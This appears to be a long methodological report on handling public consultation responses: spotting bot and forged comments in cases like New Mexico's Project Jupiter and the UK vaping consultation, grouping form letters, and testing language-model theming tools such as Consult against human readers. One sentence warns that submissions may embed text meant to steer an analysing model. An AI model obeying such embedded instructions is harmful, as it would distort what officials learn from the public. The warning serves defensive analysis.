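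Officials can run this check only if they decide, before the consultation opens, to keep the data. Ireland's health department collected no identifying information in its consultation on vaping and smoking, and told The Irish Times that it therefore could not identify any of the 15,821 responses as fraudulent. It wanted only the views of Irish residents, but took respondents' word for where they lived.

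A recent case in New Mexico shows how hard these patterns are to interpret. Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, examined all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. He found that about 60% contained the same letter in favour of the project and came from some 9,000 internet addresses, most of which had sent one comment each. About 4,700 other comments, most of them against the permit, came from 17 addresses.

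The investigation began after residents of the state's three largest cities said that their names had appeared on supportive comments without permission, after canvassers for the project had approached them. The addresses alone would suggest that the supportive comments came from an ordinary campaign and the opposing ones from bots. But the 17 addresses might instead belong to campaign websites that forward their supporters' messages from a single server. Offices and libraries can produce the same pattern on a smaller scale.

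A clearer case involved twenty-two comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Network data traced them all to one computer, which made them suspicious. The evidence of forgery came from several of the officials, who told Torrez that they had not written or authorised the comments.

Torrez wrote to the state's environment department that his letter did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment or what anyone intended. He asked the department to preserve addresses and submission times, set the flagged comments aside and mark them as unverified. He also advised it to consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify the records. "Unverified" is a good label because it keeps doubtful comments out of the count without accusing thousands of people of fraud. However, if the two large groups do not overlap, setting both aside would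 leave only about 2,100 to 2,700 of the 17,419 comments.

### The 2023 vaping consultation

Removing bots reversed the result of a UK government consultation. In October 2023 the Department of Health and Social Care began consulting on how to stop the next generation from smoking and reduce vaping among young people. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the department received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots. Among the remaining 27,921 responses, 79.6% of those that answered the question on disposable vapes supported restrictions and 18% opposed them.

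Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath used a freedom of information request to investigate the rejected responses, and published their study in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They calculated that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted every response. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed account of the study, every rejected response consisted only of multiple-choice selections, and all but two answered just three questions. More than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same number said they had heard of the consultation through social media.

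The department gave several reasons for rejecting the responses. The data did not fit the path a person would follow when filling in the form. Many responses were duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. Duplication alone is weak evidence, since two strangers with the same opinion will tick the same three boxes. The other signs are much stronger, especially together.

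Nobody outside the department has been able to check these exclusions. The department has not published its detection method. It refused Maani and Gilmore's first request because of the cost, and a narrower one because it considered the technical and demographic data exempt from disclosure. It eventually released only the content of the responses and a summary table. This is uncomfortable because the department was proposing the restrictions, and almost all the responses it threw out opposed them.

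The reversal is probably sound, even though the exact count cannot be verified. Among the accepted responses, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by about 17,000. For opponents to have been ahead, the department would have to have rejected about that many genuine responses, or nearly one in five of those it flagged. That is hard to believe given how uniform the flagged responses were.

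The study does not state what technology produced the responses, and a short script can tick three boxes without AI. *The Guardian* and Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, went beyond the evidence by attributing the responses to AI bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls them only "bot-generated". Maani and Gilmore thought the scale and uniformity of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign, consistent with the tobacco industry's past conduct, but said that their information did not allow them to attribute source, intent or sponsorship.

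These bots left the free-text boxes empty, so they could distort the tick-box percentages but not the themes drawn from the text, and they were easy to catch. A department spokesperson told *The Guardian* that its controls had worked effectively. They did work against these bots but, as Maani said, "what we can't catch, we don't know about". A program that filled in the whole form, wrote a different paragraph each time and used thousands of addresses might have gone undetected among the 27,921.

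### Asking the people named

When the text and network data don't show whether responses are genuine, officials can contact a sample of the people named and ask whether they sent the responses. This is slow, but it is the only one of these checks that tests consent directly. If enough people reply, it works on fluent, reworded text as well as on copies.

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted on rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. It usually received only a handful of comments on an agenda item, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*,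 a reprint of the *Los Angeles Times* investigation that brought the case to light.

Staff found some of the emails disturbing. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule the district had drafted. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 of the people named. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

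Three denials among five replies are a good reason to look further, but they don't show that 60% of the emails were forged. If the five told the truth, anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 emails were unauthorised. People who had never heard of the campaign may have been more likely to reply because they were alarmed, or less likely because they took the enquiry for spam. The district correctly said that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

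A better check would contact a random sample by telephone or post, since a forger may have supplied a false email address. It would also contact a comparison group of people whose responses had aroused no suspicion. Some genuine respondents will deny writing because they have forgotten clicking on a campaign link months earlier, and the denial rate in the comparison group estimates how often this happens. If 5% of the comparison group deny writing and 40% of the suspicious group do, forgery is the likely explanation for the difference.

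CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in a sponsored trade article that the company had used its own database to contact more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which is plausible for a well-targeted campaign. Clevinger also denied using AI to write these messages, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe. As with the vaping bots, the evidence does not settle whether AI was involved, but that matters less than whether the people named had agreed to the messages.

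### Did the emails change the vote?

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result. GovTech reported that agency insiders believed the emails "almost certainly" influenced the decision. Planning Magazine later stated as fact that they had swayed it. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, said in the same trade article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference".

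None of this proves that the emails changed the outcome. Klink sells campaigns and gains from taking the credit. Klink told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails were one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that any attempt to ban or penalise gas appliances would face a legal challenge. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many opponents spoke about cost. Proving that the emails were decisive would require evidence of how particular members had planned to vote before the emails arrived, and none of the reports contain it.

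In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate and copied four district attorneys on the request, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case. There were similar complaints around San Francisco, where ten people denied sending comments submitted in their names against air quality rules. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that Chevron gave $150,000 to a group accused of using AI in the fight over those rules. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

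California has since passed a law on AI and public participation, SB 1159. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in either chamber's final roll call. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), and excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" under several laws on public meetings and records. An analysis for the California Assembly proposed amendments to protect people's own use of AI, so that residents would still count as such if they used a chatbot. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill created barriers to participation while doing little about fraud.

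Their objection looks right for a case like South Coast's. The emails there carried real people's names, and an agency that receives such an email still has to find out whether the person agreed to it. The South Coast district was considering a secure comment portal, which would presumably confirm each sender's identity or email address. That would help more, but it would also put some people off. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, commenting on the vaping study, said that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

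### Counting campaign responses

After setting aside the forgeries, officials still have to decide what to do with genuine campaign responses, which can outnumber all the others. Bot Mutiny notes that in an earlier British consultation, on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses (99.6%) came from campaigns.

Suppose the council's 3,000 responses on the lorry ban include 1,800 copies of a hauliers' letter opposing it. People wrote the other 1,200 individually, and 780 of those support the ban while 420 oppose it. The council can report this in three ways:

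| Treatment of the 1,800 copies | What the council reports |
|---|---|
| Count each copy | 74% of 3,000 responses oppose the ban |
| Count the group as one response | 35% of 1,201 responses oppose the ban |
| Report them separately | 35% of 1,200 individual responses oppose the ban; 1,800 people also sent a letter opposing it |

Counting each copy recognises that 1,800 people took the trouble to send something, but the total then depends heavily on which side has the better mailing list. Counting the group as one response keeps the mailing list from dominating, but treats 1,800 people as one. Reporting the copies separately is the most informative option, and it lets readers who disagree about the value of a form letter calculate their own totals. It should be the normal choice wherever officials publish percentages.

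Officials who want only the arguments can read one copy of a form letter, along with anything individual senders added. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It encouraged agencies to use software that groups duplicates, and it allowed for posting a single example of identical comments online. It also advised agencies to let people whose names had been misused ask for the comment to be anonymised or removed from the public website.

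A forged comment may still contain a sound argument. For example, a bot may correctly point out that the diversion crosses a weak bridge. Officials should therefore read a sample of each rejected group for its substance, even when they leave the group out of the count. Whether the law requires them to consider these comments is a separate question. Before passing any response to a language model, they should also consider that it may contain text meant to steer the model, such as an instruction to rate its argument as important.

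Grouping also encourages campaigners to disguise form letters. If the council discounts the hauliers' 1,800 matching letters, the association has a strong incentive to give its members a tool that rewrites the letter for each of them. The software will then treat the next 1,800 letters as individual responses, and 74% of responses will again oppose the ban. A rival group that openly sends out a form letter will still have its responses grouped.

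Officials can reduce this temptation by asking on the form whether an organisation suggested responding, and by promising to report campaign numbers in full. Some people will not answer truthfully, so the council should describe the remaining 1,200 as responses with no detected link to a campaign, and publish the rule it used to detect links.

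## Turning free text into labels and themes

After setting aside forgeries and grouping copies, the council has 1,200 individual responses about the lorry ban and one hauliers' letter. It wants to know which arguments they contain and how often each comes up. For that it needs a theme list, which defines an agreed set of themes, and theme mapping, which assigns each response to one or more of them.

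The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the usual order of manual analysis. Analysts read some of the responses to identify common themes, train a team to apply them, and then read every response and map it to the themes. In Consult, a language model does most of the reading. The package that does this, ThemeFinder, is open source, so outsiders can look up the choices its developers made.

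### Drafting the theme list

ThemeFinder processes each consultation question separately. It sends the model the question with a batch of 50 responses at a time, and prompts it to list the themes in each batch. The council's 1,200 responses make 24 batches. If each batch yields ten themes, the council has 240 candidate themes, many of them the same theme under different names.

The package then sends the candidates back to the model in batches of up to 75 to combine similar ones. "Lorries on other roads" and "displaced traffic" can only be merged if they are in the same batch, so the package shuffles the list after each pass. It repeats this until 30 or fewer themes remain, or until further passes stop shortening the list. After one more merging pass, the model rewrites the remaining themes as clear, uniform descriptions. The threshold of 30 is a kind of target, because the package would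 put a list of 35 sensible themes through another round of merging. However, the Incubator for AI's *API reference*, which includes the code, states that the model determines the number of themes and that there is no artificial target.

A short list of themes is easier to read and to apply consistently, but it hides detail. The model may list one haulier's warning about the weak bridge as a separate theme in the first stage, but by the end it will probably have merged it into a broader theme such as "problems with the diversion route". Even if the count for that theme is accurate, an official who reads only the counts would not learn about the bridge.

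ThemeFinder partly remedies this with a separate step that flags responses containing specific examples, data or detailed reasoning, so that officials can read them in full. An optional function has the opposite effect because it merges themes towards a target of ten and by default returns only those above a 10% threshold. That suits a one-page briefing, but an analyst looking for new arguments should leave it off.

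In Consult, the policy team then reviews the draft list and can add, edit or remove themes. These officials know the proposal, so they can separate themes the model has merged if they call for different action, such as cameras and police patrols. But they usually wrote the proposal too. If they delete "the council has ignored residents", that theme disappears from every chart, and a test that only checks how well the model applied the approved list won't reveal the loss. The council can guard against this by publishing the draft list beside the approved one, with a reason for each deletion.

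Anyone who uses the free package without Consult has to arrange this approval themselves. ThemeFinder's main command goes straight from the refined list to the mapping, so a department that follows the quick-start instructions will get counts for themes that nobody has approved. It can avoid this by running the stages one at a time. *ThemeFinder*, the Incubator for AI's public introduction to the package, advises against using it for critical purposes yet.

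The 2025 evaluation examined a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. DWP had to start generating themes before the consultation closed. Late responses can differ from early ones, for example if a campaign starts in the final week, so the Incubator for AI had reviewers check 200 responses to each question after the closing date.

### Mapping each response

To map responses to themes, ThemeFinder sends the model 20 responses at a time with the whole theme list, and prompts it to identify which themes fit each response. ThemeFinder then checks that every response comes back under its own number and returns a list of any that the model could not process. The main command does not return a similar list for the theme-drafting stage, so a batch that failed there could go unnoticed.

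ThemeFinder allows several themes per response. Some analysts ask for only the main one, which makes the percentages add up to 100 but can badly distort the ranking. Suppose 500 of the 1,200 responses mention health and 300 mention enforcement, including 200 that mention both. With several labels allowed, enforcement appears in 25% of responses. If the model may give only one label and picks health whenever it comes up, enforcement falls to 8%. When several labels are allowed, analysts must decide how brief a mention can be and still count, because a model that counts passing mentions may attach five themes to every long letter.

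The mapping also needs a way to record that nothing on the list fits. In the DWP evaluation, human reviewers could choose "None of the above" for an argument missing from the list, and "No reason given" for a response without one. Consult had neither option. It could leave a response without a theme, but that did not show whether the response made an unlisted argument or gave no reason. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, and the Incubator for AI concluded that the list covered the common themes. That seems fair, but the 4.5% could well include a rare argument. For the council, 4.5% would be 54 responses, which one person could read in an afternoon.

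The wording of a prompt serves much of the purpose that training serves for a human team. *AI as a Research Assistant for Regulatory Studies* (Thevenard, 2026) describes prompts used to analyse 5,814 comments to Brazil's telecoms regulator. They were written like a codebook, the manual of definitions that human coders use. One prompt replaced the question of whether a commenter wanted more or less regulation with five narrower ones, including how strict the standards should be and how soon firms should have to comply. The model answered each with −1 for less, 1 for more or 0 for neither. Companies tended to want stricter standards, while trade associations tended to want later deadlines and lighter reporting, a difference that a single stance label would have obscured.

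Thevenard told the model to be conservative and return 0 whenever a comment was unclear. This keeps invented positions out of the data, but a 0 for the deadline can mean either that the comment didn't mention it or that it mentioned it unclearly. A separate code for "unclear" would let the analyst pass the unclear comments to a person.

For another task, Thevenard asked the model to look for signs that people listed as individuals were really writing for an organisation or interest group, and to quote the passage that showed it. After checking the quotations by hand, Thevenard moved 1,741 of 4,795 comments out of the "individual" category. Analysts can ask for quotations in theme mapping too. A simple text search can check whether the quoted words are in the response, but a person still has to judge whether those words support the label.

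A department also has to choose a model. ThemeFinder works with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and with open-weight ones such as Llama, which a department can run on its own computers. Doing so keeps the responses in-house and lets the department stay on one version for as long as it likes. Commercial models are generally stronger, but their providers update or withdraw them. The evaluation of Consult does not name the model behind it, although the choice can affect what an analysis finds. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* reports that, given the same detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude found safety and oversight provisions in a policy document that Grok missed. The article adds that ordinary variation between runs could explain such a difference.

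Finally, Consult gives officials a dashboard where they can see how often each theme appeared and open the original responses. Access to the responses matters as much as the counts, because someone who clicks on "problems with the diversion route" might still read about the bridge.

### Open extraction and fixed lists

Some analysts use open extraction, in which the model names the main theme of each response in its own words instead of choosing from a list. This needs no preparation and can bring up an argument that nobody expected. Matching responses to a fixed list gives counts that analysts can compare, but only for themes that someone has already thought of. Consult combines the two methods by using open extraction to draft the list and then counting the responses that match each theme.

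In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tried each approach on 1,260 comments about a US Department of Agriculture rule on what shops must stock to accept benefits from SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium to read the comments.

The researchers wrote the open extraction task in five ways: a minimal version, one with headings and bullet points, one with synonyms swapped in, one that told the model to act as a senior policy analyst, and one that explained each field with examples. Every version asked for the comment's stance and its main argument in one or two words. They checked the models' stance labels against their own labels for 150 comments. Average accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 95.6% across models, and the wording of the prompt made little difference.

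The themes varied far more. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each averaged well over 200 different themes per run, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. To compare the models, the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings and noted which group each model used most often for each comment. They then repeated the exercise, with ten runs per model, using a fixed list of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up in an earlier study of the same docket.

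| Result for each comment | Open extraction | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| The models disagreed on stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% figure overstates how differently the models read the comments. In one comment that the researchers present as an example of deep disagreement, the labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", and all four models agreed that the writer opposed the rule. Most officials would file those labels under one heading. The figure partly measures how well the grouping step merged near-synonyms. It is still a good reason not to count open labels directly, because a ranking of 237 overlapping themes would not help a minister.

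With the fixed list, theme accuracy was 70% for Gemini, 63% for GPT-5.4, 55% for Llama and 41% for Mistral. Mistral had the highest stance accuracy under the open prompts, so an agency that tested only stance would have chosen the model that was worst at themes.

Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list suppresses disagreement between the models without resolving it. For example, a convenience store worker wrote that the shop was already stocking more fresh food, but that having to display a set number of units would waste perishable items. With an open prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden", Gemini "Inventory waste", and Llama and Mistral "small business impact". On the fixed list, the comment plausibly fits both "Perishability" and a category for costs to business, but the prompt told the models to choose only the primary argument. If all four choose "Perishability",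 the comment counts as agreement, and the argument about the burden on small shops is not recorded.

This is convincing, although the paper's claim that the list "eliminates" deep disagreement goes too far, because 12.4% of comments still drew three or four themes. The result also seems to me as much an argument against single labels as against fixed lists, since a system that allows several themes could have recorded both of the store worker's points. The list also made agreement harder by having separate categories for nutrition, health and the relationship between the two. A model that picked a neighbouring category scored no better than one that picked an absurd one.

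The study has other limits. It covers one docket, which the researchers describe as technical and repetitive. The labels on the 150 validation comments reflect one reading of the text, and the small sample gives each theme accuracy figure a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of nine form letters. More than a third of the labels behind every percentage in the table therefore depend on how the models labelled nine texts, which is another reason to group copies before measuring anything.

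Najera and colleagues recommend running several models, keeping all their labels, and having people read the comments that the models label differently. They tried part of this on 40 comments. The four models and one human annotator labelled the comments separately, then saw labels from the others and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels, always to a theme that another model had already named. The annotator changed 21, nine of them to themes that had not come up in the first round. With only one annotator, the exercise can't show whether the revised labels were better, and the researchers don't claim it does.

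The recommendation is sensible but would take a lot of reading. Even with the fixed list, the models did not fully agree on 883 of the 1,260 comments, so people would have had to read 70% of the docket. The council could instead run a second model on a sample of responses and use the disagreements to find vague definitions in its theme list. If one model keeps labelling comments about lost sleep "noise" and the other labels them "health", the list probably doesn't specify which theme they belong to.

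### Studies with more encouraging results

Other studies have found language models useful for this kind of coding. In November 2023, researchers tested a version of GPT-4 on 1,982 submissions to the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, about a plan to allow denser housing. They judged its stance labels correct for 81.7% of submissions and its summaries of people's reasons correct for 87.3%. The work took 4.2 hours and cost $13. The council's planners had needed three to four weeks, with six people entering and summarising submissions and three reviewing them.

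Some of the stance errors came from missing context. When people complained angrily about a problem that the plan would fix, the model labelled them as opponents, but the planners, who knew the plan, recognised them as supporters. A model could mislabel the lorry response that opens with "It is a disgrace" in the same way if the prompt doesn't explain the council's proposal.

Topics were harder to label than stance in Hamilton too. The model matched submissions to a list of 11 planning topics correctly 64.2% of the time. Adding 100 worked examples to the prompt raised this to 87.3%. The researchers had picked those examples from submissions the model had handled badly and then left them out of the test, which made the test easier. But even if the model had mislabelled all 100, removing them would have raised the original score only to about 67.6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems real,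 which is a strong reason to put examples in the prompt when a theme depends on specialist terms.

Najera and colleagues read the Hamilton study as showing competitive results on stance and weaker consistency on themes, similar to their own findings. They also cite Rong and colleagues (2025), who compared language models with older methods on public sentiment about upzoning, a change in planning rules that allows denser building. According to Najera and colleagues, that study emphasised speed and feasibility, but neither shows that the labels are right.

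The largest of these studies, *Using ChatGPT to enhance public participation* (Yin, Silverman and colleagues, 2026), analysed 42,903 comments on a US proposal to move marijuana from the most restrictive category of controlled drugs to a less restrictive one. The model, GPT-4o mini, had three stances to choose from: agree, disagree, or remove marijuana from the controlled list altogether. Including the third option was a good decision, because it turned out to be the most common view. With only "support" and "oppose", people who thought the proposal didn't go far enough would have been grouped either with its supporters or with those who thought it went too far.

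Yin and colleagues counted 24,206 comments as duplicates, or 56.4% of the total (the paper reports 46.3%, which does not match its own counts). They traced these to 17 distinct texts and had the model label only those. This saves money, but one wrong label would misplace about 1,400 comments on average. An analyst with so few distinct texts should label them by hand.

The study provides weaker evidence that the labels were right. Researchers compared the model's labels with their own for about 1% of the comments and used the results to refine the categories, but they do not report how often the two agreed. Their five themes, finalised after test runs, include "advocacy for some type of change". That describes most comments on most proposed rules, so an official could learn nothing useful from it even if the model applied it perfectly.

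### Who decides which themes exist

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of finding themes in the same 63 United Nations documents about AI. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) summarises the results. Hand coding by five experts set the standard for depth. A statistical topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics at very little cost but gave no quotations to support them.

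The other two approaches used language models. In the assisted approach, a custom version of GPT-4 followed a written protocol and produced 713 codes (short labels for particular passages), each with a quotation. The researchers then built 12 themes from the codes. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) had piloted this approach on the same documents in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*. One of their codes was "UN's Role in AI Governance", with the quotation "The United Nations stands ready to be a universal platform for discussion."

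The fully scripted approach sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions and produced 473 codes. Because the model handled every document separately, the output contained 57 overlapping themes. The researchers needed two more passes to reduce them to nine, using criteria they had to write themselves. Leam concludes that whoever writes those criteria "decides which themes exist". ThemeFinder's limit of 30 and the officials who edit the list in Consult also determine which themes exist, so people still have to make these decisions when the analysis is automated, but at different points in the process.

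All four approaches found the same core subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation. The experts also noticed assumptions and relationships implicit in the documents, while the models missed important context. Turobov and Coyle recommend the assisted approach as the default, in which the model does the first coding and analysts develop the themes. This fits the Hamilton and SNAP results, where models did better on stance than on themes. But UN documents are long, edited and few, while consultation responses are usually short, unedited and numerous. An analyst can reasonably build 12 themes from 713 codes by hand, but not from the tens of thousands a large consultation would produce. At that scale the model has to do some of the merging, as it does in ThemeFinder.

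### What to fix before the full run

A careful analyst reads some of the responses before using a model. Thevenard spent more than 40 days reading comments before switching to a model, and found that this helped in interpreting the results. The council doesn't need 40 days, but reading 100 random responses would show its analysts how residents talk about the ban. They should also check that the text is complete. In the SNAP docket, 13 attachments were scanned images, and the software extracted only about 15 characters of nonsense from each. A model may well assign a theme to text like that.

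Each theme then needs a definition that settles the likely doubtful cases. One entry on the council's list might read:

> The label "Problems with the diversion route" applies when a response names a difficulty on the roads lorries would use instead, such as a school, a tight junction, a weak bridge or noise. It does not apply to general remarks that traffic will "just go elsewhere".

Before the full run, the analyst should write down:

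- the question, the description of the proposal that the model will see, and the full prompt
- the approved theme list, the draft it came from, and who made the changes
- whether a response can have several themes, and what happens to unclear ones and those that fit nothing
- the exact model version and its settings
- how the analysis treats copies, attachments and responses that the model fails to process
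- how closely the labels must match those of human readers for the results to be usable

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends setting that last figure in advance, based on what the labels are for. Otherwise, analysts may be tempted to keep adjusting the prompt until the score looks respectable and then declare it good enough. The guide also advises against using the human-labelled sample for examples in the prompt, so that the sample remains a fair test.

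*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of 49 policy documents, shows that a useful record can be short. In a few paragraphs, it gives the date of the run (7 July 2026), the model used for each stage, the prompts, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Readers can see that the first two stages used GPT-5.4 and the third used the older GPT-4o mini, and can ask whether the change affected the results. Thevenard also recommends keeping the logs and, where possible, rerunning part of the coding with a second model.

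Someone other than the prompt's author should proofread it. The fixed-list prompt in the SNAP study contained 17 categories but referred to "20 rubric definitions", and it allowed a stance value that none of the 17 used. A colleague could have caught both mistakes in five minutes, though nobody knows whether they affected the labels.

Officials can change a definition after the mapping has begun, as long as the model then maps every response again. Otherwise the counts would mix two definitions. Remapping the council's 1,200 responses takes 60 batches of 20, so cost is not a good reason to keep the old labels.

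## Testing the model's labels against human readers

The model's labels for the council's 1,200 responses will look equally tidy whether they are right or wrong. The UK's Department for Transport, which built a Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, had hoped to use the model's probabilities to find doubtful labels. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the model gave a near-certain probability to every label the team tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong. The council therefore can't rely on the model to flag its own mistakes and has to compare its labels with those of people who have read the responses.

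### Labelling a sample by hand

The comparison starts with a random sample, say 400 of the 1,200 responses. A sample of the earliest responses, or of those an analyst found interesting, would only show how well the model labels responses like those. At least two people then label every response in the sample, using the same theme list and definitions as the model, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

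The council needs a second reader because it has no set of correct labels to check the model against. If a single reader disagrees with the model, nobody can tell whether the model made a mistake or the reader has an unusual idea of what counts as "health". If two readers often disagree with each other, the definitions are probably too vague, and the council should fix them before judging the model.

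### Precision, recall and F1

The resident's complaint about ten years of delay, a daughter's asthma and the need for cameras has three plausible themes. Suppose the model labels it "health" and "enforcement", while a reader chooses those two labels and "delay by the council".

- Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reader also gave: 2/2 = 1.
- Recall is the share of the reader's labels that the model found: 2/3, or about 0.67.
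- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.8.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot score well by applying every label. If the model gave this response all 15 themes on a list, recall would be 1 and precision would be 3/15, or 0.2. Their ordinary average would be 0.6, but F1 would be 0.33.

F1 also equals twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels the two gave, which here is 4/5. Swapping the model and the reader doesn't change the score, so F1 can also compare two people without anyone deciding which of them is right.

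The evaluators of Consult calculate F1 for each response and then average the scores, so that long responses with many themes don't dominate. But this average barely changes when the model misses a rare theme. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 responses mention the weak bridge, and the model misses it every time but correctly labels the two other themes in each. Those responses each score 0.8, and the overall average falls by only 0.002. The council should therefore also calculate precision and recall for each theme. But a random sample of 400 will contain only about four of the 12 responses, too few to measure recall for that theme reliably.

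### How far readers agree with each other

The simplest measure of agreement counts every yes-or-no decision about every theme, and it greatly overstates how well readers agree. If two readers each assign two of 15 themes to a response and have none in common, they still agree on the 11 themes that neither chose, or 73%. The CAT's overall agreement with people, above 92%, includes many cases where neither chose the theme.

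Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers check 100 responses for the theme "problems with the diversion route". Each finds it in 10, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 responses, five with the theme and 85 without, even though each missed half of what the other found. If each had picked 10 responses at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

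Standards for a good score vary. The Department for Transport cites one scale on which a kappa of 0.71 is "substantial" agreement and a stricter one on which it is "moderate". For F1, the evaluation of Consult cites explainer pages on commercial websites, some of which put a good score above 0.7 and others at 0.8 to 0.9. A better standard is how well people agree with each other on the same responses.

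### Consult in Scotland

For the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, six officials divided the answers among themselves. They looked at the themes Consult had given each answer and ticked or unticked boxes where they disagreed. The Incubator for AI compared the original mapping with the corrected one and found an average F1 of 0.76. The officials left 60% of the mappings unchanged.

Only one official checked each answer, so the trial could not measure how often officials agree with each other. The Incubator instead used figures from an earlier, unpublished evaluation, in which two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 and chose identical themes 62% of the time. Consult agreed with people slightly less than those two reviewers agreed with each other, but the comparison is between consultations with different themes.

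The UK government announced that Consult had produced "nearly identical results" to officials. This is mostly fair for the ranking of themes. On average, themes moved about one place or less when the officials' corrected counts replaced Consult's, although in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places.

Small shifts in the counts can change which theme ranks first. For one question, Consult found 318 mentions of the leading theme and 277 of the next. After the officials' corrections, the first theme had 250 mentions and the second had 329. The same three themes remained at the top, and the Incubator describes the top three as unchanged. But their order did change, so a minister who asked what people had mentioned most would have got a different answer after the corrections.

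Consult was also poor at noticing arguments that the theme list left out. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no reason where a person saw one. Part of the gap came from the officials, who sometimes used "Other" for answers that were simply negative, or overlooked a theme already on the list. They also concluded afterwards that Consult's longer draft list had covered most of the missing themes, and that they should have changed the draft less.

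### The Independent Water Commission

Consult then analysed responses to a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. It presents these as an increase on the 0.76 from the Scottish consultation, but the two consultations had different questions, themes and reviewers, so the higher scores do not show that the tool had improved.

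The announcement also states that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because Consult could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other. If agreement means identical themes, Consult can have matched both groups only on answers where the groups matched each other, which were 55% of the total. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore at most (83 + 55)/2, or 69%. That is still above 55%, but by much less than the announcement implies.

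The Independent Water Commission (2025) had policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. The good scores therefore come only from answers to set questions and don't cover the long technical letters, where a tool might most easily miss something.

### Pathways to Work

The largest evaluation covered Pathways to Work, the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits. 125 people checked Consult's mapping of 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Two people separately checked the same 1,000 answers to each question in the "double review" phase, and one person checked each of up to 5,000 answers per question in the "single review" phase. The Incubator for AI also tested Consult on answers collected through a campaign website.

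| Answers checked | Comparison | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000, double review | Reviewer with reviewer | 0.710 |
| 70,738, single review | Consult with reviewer | 0.816 |
| 3,400, after the consultation closed | Consult with reviewer | 0.849 |
| 3,000 from the campaign, double review | Reviewer with reviewer | about 0.48 |
| 3,000 from the campaign, double review | Consult with each reviewer | about 0.46 and 0.42 |
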